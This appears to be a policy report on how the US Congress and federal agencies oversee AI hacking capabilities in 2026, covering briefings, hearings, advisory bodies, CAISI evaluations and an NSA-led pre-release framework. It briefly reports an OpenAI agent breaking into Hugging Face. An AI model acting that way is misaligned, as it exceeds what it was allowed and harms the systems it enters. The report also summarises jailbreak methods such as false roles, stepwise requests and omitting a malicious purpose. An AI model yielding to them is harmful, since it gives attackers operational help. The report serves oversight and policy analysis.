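On 22 April, the committee invited all members of the House to try "jailbroken" AI models, which have had their safeguards bypassed or removed. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre that studies terrorism and technology ran the session. Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article. The researchers had also asked two models to plan an attack on the celebrations of the country's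 250th anniversary. The model with its safeguards intact refused, but the jailbroken one gave step-by-step instructions.

This was the only session of the spring series known to have been given by government researchers instead of a company. Members could type in their own questions, which makes a demonstration harder to script. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterwards that AI needed guardrails, and Ogles told reporters that Congress was "light years behind".

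The demonstration proved less than the reactions suggest. It showed that people can remove a model's safeguards with tools that are easy to get, but not that the model's answers would have worked. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that the models had explained how to make a nuclear bomb, but a fluent explanation can be wrong or leave out the hard parts, and Politico mentioned no attempt to check. The organisers concealed the models' names, so outside experts could not repeat the exercise. Most of it concerned bombings and shootings. Members would have learned little about how well an unrestricted model can hack, because removing safeguards reduces refusals without changing the model's skill.

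The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave committee staff separate classified briefings on their newest models. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of customers. Axios reported that the briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Staff who attend such briefings prepare the members' questions, so a briefing without members can still improve a later hearing.

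On 13 May, Graham returned with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, and they showed members Mythos finding and reasoning about software vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* and Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* both relied on anonymous attendees. According to them, members asked how to keep America's lead in computing power, whether federal agencies were using Mythos and what such models meant for water systems and local governments. Members also asked about the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude in certain ways. Neither article gives Anthropic's answers.

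Thompson and both subcommittee leaders, Ogles and Ramirez, missed the session. Ramirez's office said her staff would tell her what happened.

### What a live demonstration can and cannot prove

A member who watches a model read a program, identify a possible flaw and test it can understand within minutes why the model's owner hesitates to release it, which a page of scores cannot convey. But the company chooses the task, and any sensible presenter picks one the model does reliably. Mythos Preview completed AISI's best-known simulated network in three of ten attempts, so a single live run of that task would probably have failed in front of the committee. When the demonstration succeeds, the audience cannot tell how often the model fails, how much help it had or whether an older and cheaper model could do the same.

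The committee could reduce this problem without testing models itself. Its staff could choose the software shortly before the session, ask to see several runs in a row and have the company try an older model on the same task. They could also invite someone from CAISI to watch. Neither article on the May briefing mentions any of these steps.

A demonstration can also work as a sales presentation. A committee aide said the session on 13 May had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies, including civilian cyber defenders. The aide may well be right, and CISA reportedly lacked full access at the time. But a company in a dispute with the Defense Department would also want Congress to reach that conclusion. No competitor, critic or independent tester was there to suggest another way to spend the money.

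Garbarino told Axios that the meetings with companies help the committee identify risks and make sure that Congress "is asking the right questions". That doesn't explain why the meetings are closed to the public. The staff briefings of 23 April were classified, which is reason enough to close them. The Mythos session was apparently not classified, since Democrats asked Anthropic for a classified briefing as well. There are still good reasons to keep such a session private, because a company may need to discuss unrepaired flaws and a public demonstration of a new exploit could help attackers.

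In closed sessions, the public cannot hold speakers to what they said. There is no transcript, and none of the accounts mentions an oath. If a company tells members in May that its safeguards are strong and the safeguards fail in August, nobody outside the room can compare the claim with the result. A short public notice after each closed session could list who spoke, which model they showed and what they asked Congress to do, without revealing technical secrets.

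### The hearing of 4 June 2026

CyberScoop's *House panel poised to hold hearing centered on AI impact on cyber* described the June hearing as the public conclusion of this private series and as the subcommittee's second hearing on AI and cybersecurity, after the one in December. But the subcommittee had already held a hearing on securing AI in June 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection (119th Congress)*.

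Ogles had planned a hearing on Mythos, but no one from Anthropic or OpenAI testified. Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, which both companies fund, and said at the start that he had not come to advocate particular policies. When Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked whether America needed its own strategy for open-weight models, Meserole replied that the forum worked on safety and security and that he could not speak about how companies develop models. The other witnesses were Joyce of Google, Cable of the software security company Corridor and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

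The president had signed his order on AI and cybersecurity two days earlier, and much of the discussion was about how it would work. Members also asked about Chinese models, AI tools that write software, small utilities and government surveillance. Only four members asked questions: Ogles, Ramirez, Fong and Magaziner. Because attendance was low, each got a second turn and Ogles got a third, but that still made only nine turns of about five minutes each.

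Hendrix's transcript shows how easily a witness can fill that time. Ogles asked Joyce how the government could regulate AI to protect the public without falling behind China. Joyce spoke about Google's reports on hackers and called for "bold and responsible regulation", but named no rule that Google would support or oppose. Ogles thanked her and called on the next member. Cable was more specific, urging Congress to require security checks on the AI tools that write software for the government. He also said that giving such tools the right instructions in advance had cut vulnerabilities by 60% among Corridor's customers. Cable has expertise and his figure may be accurate, but Corridor sells that service, and nobody at the hearing asked how the company had measured the reduction.

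The public format did produce information that a private briefing might not have. Meserole said that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, for fear of breaking antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. They had not discussed how to stop it. Congress can fix this legal problem, and Ogles asked the witnesses to send him suggestions.

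Guariglia objected that the government might use early access to powerful models to find flaws in widely used software and keep them secret for its own spying. He said that the NSA had done this before, and that hostile hackers had later exploited the same flaws. The company witnesses had not mentioned this risk. A committee that hears only from developers and security firms is unlikely to hear about it, because those companies also want the government as a customer. When Ramirez asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system protecting a city's water supply shut it down by mistake, Guariglia said he didn't know. The question was better suited to a lawyer or a CISA official, but the panel included neither.

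At the hearing, Magaziner said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him in recent weeks that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. He withheld their names to protect their confidentiality. He based his argument for government vetting of new models partly on those private conversations, which the other members and the public could not check.

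### The investigation of Chinese models

Garbarino and Moolenaar opened their joint investigation in April, the month after a hearing on Chinese AI and robotics. The House Homeland Security Committee said the investigation concerns the security risks of adopting AI models developed in China. This scope is broader than hacking, since a Chinese model can help an attacker but can also create a risk for an American company that chooses it for its low price.

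Coates had given an example of the second risk in December. He cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that many companies use to write software. The model wrote code with more security flaws when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects that the Chinese government dislikes. Coates said the cause might be the training data rather than a deliberate trap. Either way, a company that does not know where its software came from would not know to look for the flaws. He recommended that software suppliers list the AI models in their products and each model's origin.

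At the June hearing, Ogles asked the witnesses what a company should find out before it uses a Chinese model in its software development. All four made reasonable points about AI policy, but none answered the question. Joyce talked about criminals who use older models, and Meserole about preventing distillation. Cable said that companies choose Chinese models because they are the best open ones, and that the remedy was to build better American ones. Guariglia said that American models also threaten privacy when the law is weak.

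An investigation suits such a question better than a hearing, because staff can request documents over several months, compare the answers and send follow-up questions. If an American company refuses to say which models it uses, Garbarino can subpoena it. He has much less power over a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so the committee could ask CAISI or a university to download them and repeat a test such as CrowdStrike's. The committee needs the developer's permission to examine a closed American model like Mythos.

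### Twelve witnesses, none from a federal agency

The subcommittee's hearings of December 2025, June 2026 and December 2026 have twelve witnesses in all. Ten come from companies, investors or industry groups.

| Hearing | AI developers and their forum | Security companies, investors and industry groups | Advocacy and research groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Logan Graham (Anthropic), Royal Hansen (Google) | Eddy Zervigon (Quantum XChange), Michael Coates (Seven Hill Ventures) | None |
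| 4 June 2026 | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum) | Jack Cable (Corridor Security) | Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) |
| 10 December 2026 (scheduled) | None | Rob Lee (Dragos), Stacy O'Mara (Armadin), Tatyana Bolton (Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition) | Aya Ibrahim (AI Now Institute) |

None of them works for CISA, CAISI, the NSA or any other federal agency. The absence of federal officials was somewhat excusable in June, when they had had only two days to study the president's order. But Ogles considers CISA's work under the order a central question for his subcommittee, and the December list still includes no one from CISA.

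Officials do testify about AI at other hearings, though usually in passing. On 3 June, the day before the subcommittee's hearing, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin appeared before the full House Homeland Security Committee to discuss his department's budget. According to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026), a summary for airport executives, immigration and border security dominated the session.

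Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who wrote the law that created CISA, asked Secretary Mullin about the new AI clearinghouse. *McCaul Discusses FIFA World Cup Security Preparations and More With Secretary Mullin* (2026), from McCaul's office, includes the full exchange. McCaul said that Congress had meant the Department of Homeland Security to lead such work and was concerned that the president had chosen the Treasury. Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain, that he and the Treasury secretary talked all the time and that CISA was a partner in the effort. He gave no evidence about the threats and did not say what would happen if the two departments disagreed. McCaul called the answer "excellent", and his turn ended.

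Mullin said CISA had around 2,200 employees and probably needed about 2,800, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. The agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce during the president's second term. Members of Congress now have an official estimate of the shortage, which a company witness could not have given them, and they can hold Mullin to it.

Other officials have appeared before other committees. CyberScoop's *House Homeland Security Committee*, a page of the outlet's coverage, shows CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, at a House Appropriations hearing in April. It also shows Mullin with the director of national intelligence and the FBI's deputy director at the full Homeland Security Committee's hearing on threats to the country on 18 November. The House Homeland Security Committee had to ask Anthropic about Mythos, while the leaders of the Senate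 Intelligence Committee could hear what the NSA knew about the model. Government Executive reported in May that Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had briefed him and the chairman on Mythos.

### The hearing of 10 December 2026

The subcommittee has scheduled three hours for its next hearing, "Not If, But When", which will cover frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's witness list includes no AI developer, unlike the lists for the two earlier hearings. Lee's company, Dragos, protects industrial equipment, and Bolton's coalition represents businesses in the same field. Lee and Bolton should both be able to explain what an AI-assisted attack would do to a power station or a waterworks, which Graham and Joyce could explain only from the attacker's side.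 O'Mara is the policy chief of another security company, and Ibrahim comes from a research institute that often criticises the large AI companies.

These witnesses depend less on the developers' goodwill but know less about the developers' unreleased models. None of them can speak for the government on whether it is ready for a major incident, which is one of the hearing's subjects. Members could get some of the missing facts by sending written questions to CISA and the developers afterwards. They would have little time to use the answers, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and a new chair will then decide whom to call.

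## Where Congress gets technical advice that does not come from AI companies

Brecheen, who said many members felt unqualified to discuss AI and hacking, also called the December 2025 hearing an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025). A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. There, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI was "going to kill us", according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. To judge such answers, members need advice from people with technical knowledge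 and no commercial interest in AI.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also gives Congress technical advice. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. The team's staff hold 42 doctorates in fields from microbiology to aerospace engineering, so only some of them can work on AI. A separate GAO team specialises in information technology and cybersecurity.

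Any member or committee can ask GAO's experts for a quick consultation. The experts comment on draft bills, analyse data or brief staff, sometimes within 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024 they also helped committee staff prepare for science and technology hearings 15 times. Before one hearing on risky biological research, they gave a technical briefing and drafted questions for the witnesses. Nobody asked Graham in December 2025 which organisations the hackers had broken into, and similar help might have prompted that question.

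GAO's written work takes longer. A Science & Tech Spotlight explains a subject in two pages. A technology assessment is a full report on how a technology works, the problems it raises and what policymakers could do about them. The last column of the table applies AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months to the time each product takes.

| GAO product | Time to produce | Number produced | Growth in the length of hacking task models can complete |
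|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | From 24 hours | Over 90 in 2024 | Almost none |
| Spotlight | About 3 months | 53 from 2019 to early 2025 | 1.6 times |
| Technology assessment | At least 7 months for the one on AI and cybersecurity | 32 from 2019 to early 2025 | 2.8 times |

Committees have to compete for GAO's longer reports. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that reports required by law come first and make up about half of GAO's ongoing work. Together with requests from Congress, they take up at least 95% of its resources. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) asks for funding for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. That figure covers all of GAO, but a smaller staff will make it harder to keep specialists available for urgent questions.

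GAO published a Spotlight on the malicious use of generative AI on 15 December 2025, two days before the subcommittee's hearing. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) explains that attackers can get past a model's safeguards by giving it a false role, or by leading it to a harmful result in small, innocent-looking steps. The hackers who misused Claude had done much the same when they posed as security testers and divided up their attacks. GAO also warned that developers' incentives favour performance over security, a concern that a witness from an AI developer is unlikely to raise.

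### How long one assessment took

GAO published its full assessment of AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026, but it is unclear when the work began. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in a database kept by a network of parliamentary technology advisers, gives a start date of May 2026. That must be too late, because Brown had already listed the assessment in her testimony of 15 April. The assessment therefore took at least seven months, during which Moonshot released Kimi K3 and OpenAI released both of the Astra models that later solved AISI's hardest range.

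GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on research and agency documents, interviews with specialists and a meeting of several days with experts from government, industry and universities. These methods are good for explaining a field, but they cannot show how well a new model hacks. The report's two main examples are attacks from February and June 2026, which it describes using industry reporting. GAO has no commercial interest when it judges such reporting, but it depends on companies for some of the facts.

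A panel convened by the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government, concluded in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. The lack of such criteria matters to anyone reading a developer's test scores. A family fund paid for the panel's work, according to the National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*.

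The panel expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term. AI can greatly shorten the work of finding flaws and writing exploits, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them. The panel thought restricting access to the best models could give defenders more time, but not for long, because open-weight models with similar abilities follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar arguments for giving defenders early access, and the panel's view gives members of Congress a reason to take those arguments seriously without having to trust either company.

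GAO's 16 policy options will probably stay useful for longer than any test score, because a member of Congress could write a bill based on any of them without knowing which model is currently best at hacking. The options include requiring a person to approve important actions by AI security tools, keeping a simpler system ready in case the AI fails, and building more places to test AI. GAO does not recommend one option over another.

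GAO's staff sometimes test AI products themselves. In spring 2026 they got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained plans for physical attacks, but GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, did not become public until 18 November.

### The Congressional Research Service, committee staff and fellows

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress. Any member, committee or aide can ask it a question in confidence. Its analysts may answer a simple question by phone the same day, or take weeks over a private memo or a public report. They explain policy options without recommending one. CRS has several hundred employees, but they cover every subject Congress deals with.

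CRS is best at explaining law and procedure, as it does in its guides to committee investigations and to control of federal agencies. These subjects change slowly, so a guide from 2021 can still be useful in 2026. A CRS analyst can explain whether Ogles could issue a subpoena, or summarise what AISI has published about a model. But CRS does not run its own hacking tests, so its account of a model is limited by the published evidence.

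In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration examined the scientific help that Congress received, mainly from GAO and CRS. It found gaps in four of the six kinds of support it considered: consultations, shorter reports, contact with outside experts and the study of long-term trends. GAO wrote in 2025 that it had substantially closed those gaps. The increase in its staff and consultations supports that claim, although GAO was assessing its own work for the committees that fund it.

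Committee staff are the advisers closest to the members. They work for the chair or the senior member of the minority, suggest witnesses and draft questions. They can answer a member in minutes, and those with security clearances can attend classified briefings, as some did in April 2026. But the subcommittee has few staff, and they also cover the rest of cybersecurity. Some of their knowledge may be lost in January, when Democrats take over the committee and gain control of most of its staff budget.

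Technical fellows can provide some of this advice. Organisations such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Offices apply to host a fellow or interview candidates. A fellow who has worked in computer security could read a new test result on the day it appears and tell the member which tasks the model failed. Few other advisers can do that every week. However, fellows leave just as they have learned how Congress works, and an outside organisation usually pays them. Some donors have their own aims in AI policy, so an office should ask who funds the fellowship.

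### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a separate agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Committees requested the studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided which to approve. OTA's staff worked with panels of outside experts and, like GAO today, usually offered options instead of a single recommendation. A major study often took more than a year.

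Congress cut off funding for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for fiscal year 1996, and the office closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and closing OTA let them start with Congress's own budget. Critics also said its studies duplicated work done elsewhere and came too late to affect votes. Some conservatives thought it favoured Democrats, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan.

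The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office just by funding it. In May 2025, 34 representatives led by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked for $6 million to do that. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment*, they argued that OTA had given members unbiased advice for more than two decades, and named AI and facial recognition among the subjects it could study.

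One objection to the proposed Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has been writing technology assessments since 2002. OTA would also be small: GAO's 2026 budget works out at about $269,000 per employee, so at the same cost $6 million would pay for about 22 people. They would have to cover all of science and technology, and working in a new agency would not make their studies faster.

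A revived OTA could be more useful for looking ahead. Its board would give both parties a say in what it studied, and its staff would not have to fit long-term questions around GAO's other duties. A clear explanation in 2024 of why models were likely to become good hackers would have helped Congress more than a quick report on Mythos in 2026. But GAO now also publishes papers on future technologies, and Congress could fund it to do more. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office, and that compromise seems the better use of a few million dollars.

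### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) announced a caucus on AI safety, a voluntary group of members who share an interest in the subject. Besides these three co-chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called that number notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

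The caucus plans to support bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts and arrange briefings soon after a serious AI incident. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent as a reason for members to learn more. The briefings could reach people who don't attend the subcommittee's own sessions, including members who aren't on any committee responsible for AI. The caucus would invite developers as well as officials and independent experts. The developer will often know the most in the first days after an incident, so a fast briefing could leave members dependent on the company whose model caused it.

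A caucus cannot issue a subpoena, hold an official hearing or send a bill to the House floor. It has no budget or staff of its own, so its members' aides do the work. It must register again in January, when the new Congress begins.

The caucus's influence will therefore depend on which members join and what other committees they sit on. Among the founding members, Jim Himes is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees much of the NSA's work, and Zoe Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, which oversees CAISI. Ogles and Ramirez are not founding members, nor are Garbarino and Thompson, who lead the full Homeland Security Committee. If none of the four joins, the caucus will need another way to get its experts' advice to the subcommittee.

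Earlier groups have had mixed results. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, which Beyer also co-chairs, already brings in experts from universities, government and business. According to the Senate AI Caucus's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, 15 of that caucus's bills have become law since 2019. The examples it gives passed as parts of much larger laws, so senators with influence over those laws must have helped. Some of the bills might have passed without a caucus.

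Beyer also served on a House task force on AI, with 12 members from each party. In December 2024 it published a 273-page report with more than 80 recommendations. All 24 members endorsed 14 bills, but Beyer said that even those that got through committee then stalled, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025).

### Who could follow a model that changes within months

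GAO's consultation service is the most promising of these sources, because its experts can answer quickly and do not leave after a year or an election. In one case they advised a committee's staff continuously for six months while it prepared several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. Ogles, or whoever succeeds him in January, could ask for a similar arrangement on hacking, with suggested questions before each hearing and a short update whenever AISI, CAISI or a developer publishes important results. A committee aide or fellow would have to read the updates and know when to ask for more.

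This would cost far less than a new agency and would let the subcommittee rely less on company briefings. But GAO's advisers could compare only the results they were allowed to see. Before a model is released, the most important results may be available only to its developer and the agencies that test it.

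## How agencies test a model before release

Federal officials have two ways to study a model before its developer releases it. CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements, the first of which date from 2024. The June 2026 order added a classified process, in which the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models. The administration has not publicly explained how the two processes relate to each other.

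### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. No law establishes it or lists its duties, so a Commerce secretary could probably reorganise it or change its work without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

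CAISI cannot require developers to submit their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI tests the three new partners' models before release to find out whether the models' abilities pose cybersecurity risks.

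The agreements let CAISI test models with fewer safeguards than customers get. In its published tests, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services with the "system-level" safeguards switched off. These are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The models still had the refusals that developers train into them, so CAISI's scores may slightly understate what a model could do for someone who had stolen its weights and trained the refusals away.

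For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. At GAO's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 37 people, with nothing left for computing. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI may hire. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though it could have good reasons to want a capable tester.

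In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

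In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause may have applied mainly to American models. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

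### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

The first of the July reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI tested the model after its release, but the report describes CAISI's methods in detail and compares GLM-5.2 with American models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview.

CAISI's evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers. To check that they had set it up properly, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. They then used two public tests of hacking ability. On ExploitBench, they counted how many of 16 milestones towards a full exploit the model reached for each of 41 browser flaws. The other test, CTF-Archive, draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

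| Model | ExploitBench, share of milestones reached | CTF-Archive, share of challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI combined these results with older tests using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

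CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the evaluators used a known trick to get around its training. But it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, so an attacker would only have to leave out the malicious purpose to get its help.

The evaluation did not include a test on a simulated network, where AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind. Scores also depend on the set-up. When UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 later in July, they scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench instead of 21.4%.

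The scores also show why it is hard to set a threshold for dangerous models. Mythos Preview did best at writing exploits, while GPT-5.5 did best at capture-the-flag challenges. A pass mark of 50% on ExploitBench would have singled out only Mythos Preview. The same mark on CTF-Archive would have added GPT-5.5 and narrowly missed Opus 4.8. Officials who choose the test therefore partly choose which companies' models come under review.

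The Kimi K3 assessment came closer to a test before release. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, they could run only a few tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### From early plans to a signed order

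The White House began discussing a new system with developers soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In late April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. Separately, the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official called talk of executive orders "speculation".

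The administration postponed a draft order in May, and the president signed the final version on 2 June. The final order offers the government first access without a veto, as some officials had wanted. It gives the central decision to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. It does not require government offices to wait for a test before using a model.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the new process together. They had to consult the Commerce Department and the president's advisers on science and cybersecurity. The published text leaves most of the practical details to these officials.

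Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model and plans to give it to a group of banks and software makers on 1 March 2027, weeks before a public launch. The developer may ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, but it doesn't have to, and section 3 gives officials no way to start the process themselves.

If the developer asks, officials assess the model through a "classified benchmarking process". This measures only advanced cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold for qualifying is also classified. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide whether the developer learns the results.

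The NSA's director then decides whether the model is covered. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto. The Commerce Department, through NIST, helps design the process, but the director does not have to consult it about a particular model. CAISI's evaluators therefore have no guaranteed part in the decision, even if they have already tested the model under their own agreement.

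If the director designates the model, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". In the example, this period could begin on 30 January. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which comes before public release, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty companies without a public launch, and under this process the government could have had it before those companies did.

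Thirty days should be enough to run the tests. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took less than a day, so evaluators could repeat such a test many times. Thirty days is much less likely to be enough to repair any flaws the model finds in other companies' software. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets during the thirty days, including safeguards against theft by insiders, but leaves the terms to the framework.

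The government also works with the developer to choose the trusted partners. This is meant to help defenders of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing the partners. At the June hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned of a "tiered regime" in which companies on good terms with the administration could get the best defensive tools while others remained exposed. A bank that is left out could face attackers with similar models before it gets one itself.

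Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, so a developer may skip every step and release its model. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a designation.

The law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that wide participation could turn the voluntary process into an expected standard, and that companies staying out could face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Later in June, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Developers deciding whether to cooperate now have to consider this power to block models as well as the order.

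### What is known of the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with representatives of companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who had heard about the White House meetings and spoke anonymously to reporters.

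Several sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. The definition also seems broader than the order's, because national security risks could include biological weapons as well as hacking. A developer reading both might not know which abilities would lead to a review.

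During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, which could bring in more kinds of expertise but also make it harder to find out who was responsible for a mistake.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes it more likely that customers receive the version that was tested. But a developer who learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has less time to fix it and more reason to argue that it isn't serious.

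The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told companies that they were considering adding such models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Although a voluntary American process was unlikely to reach many Chinese developers, an American company would have good reason to test an open-weight model before release because it could not recall the model afterwards.

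Some companies gave the government early access to their models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the debut of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the framework was likely to mirror the evaluations already under way. So the largest developers may have had to change little, while a smaller company without such contacts would have more to learn.

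The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House still decided to keep the framework private and give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that had not been briefed might stay away because they knew too little about the terms. By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit connected with the framework, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

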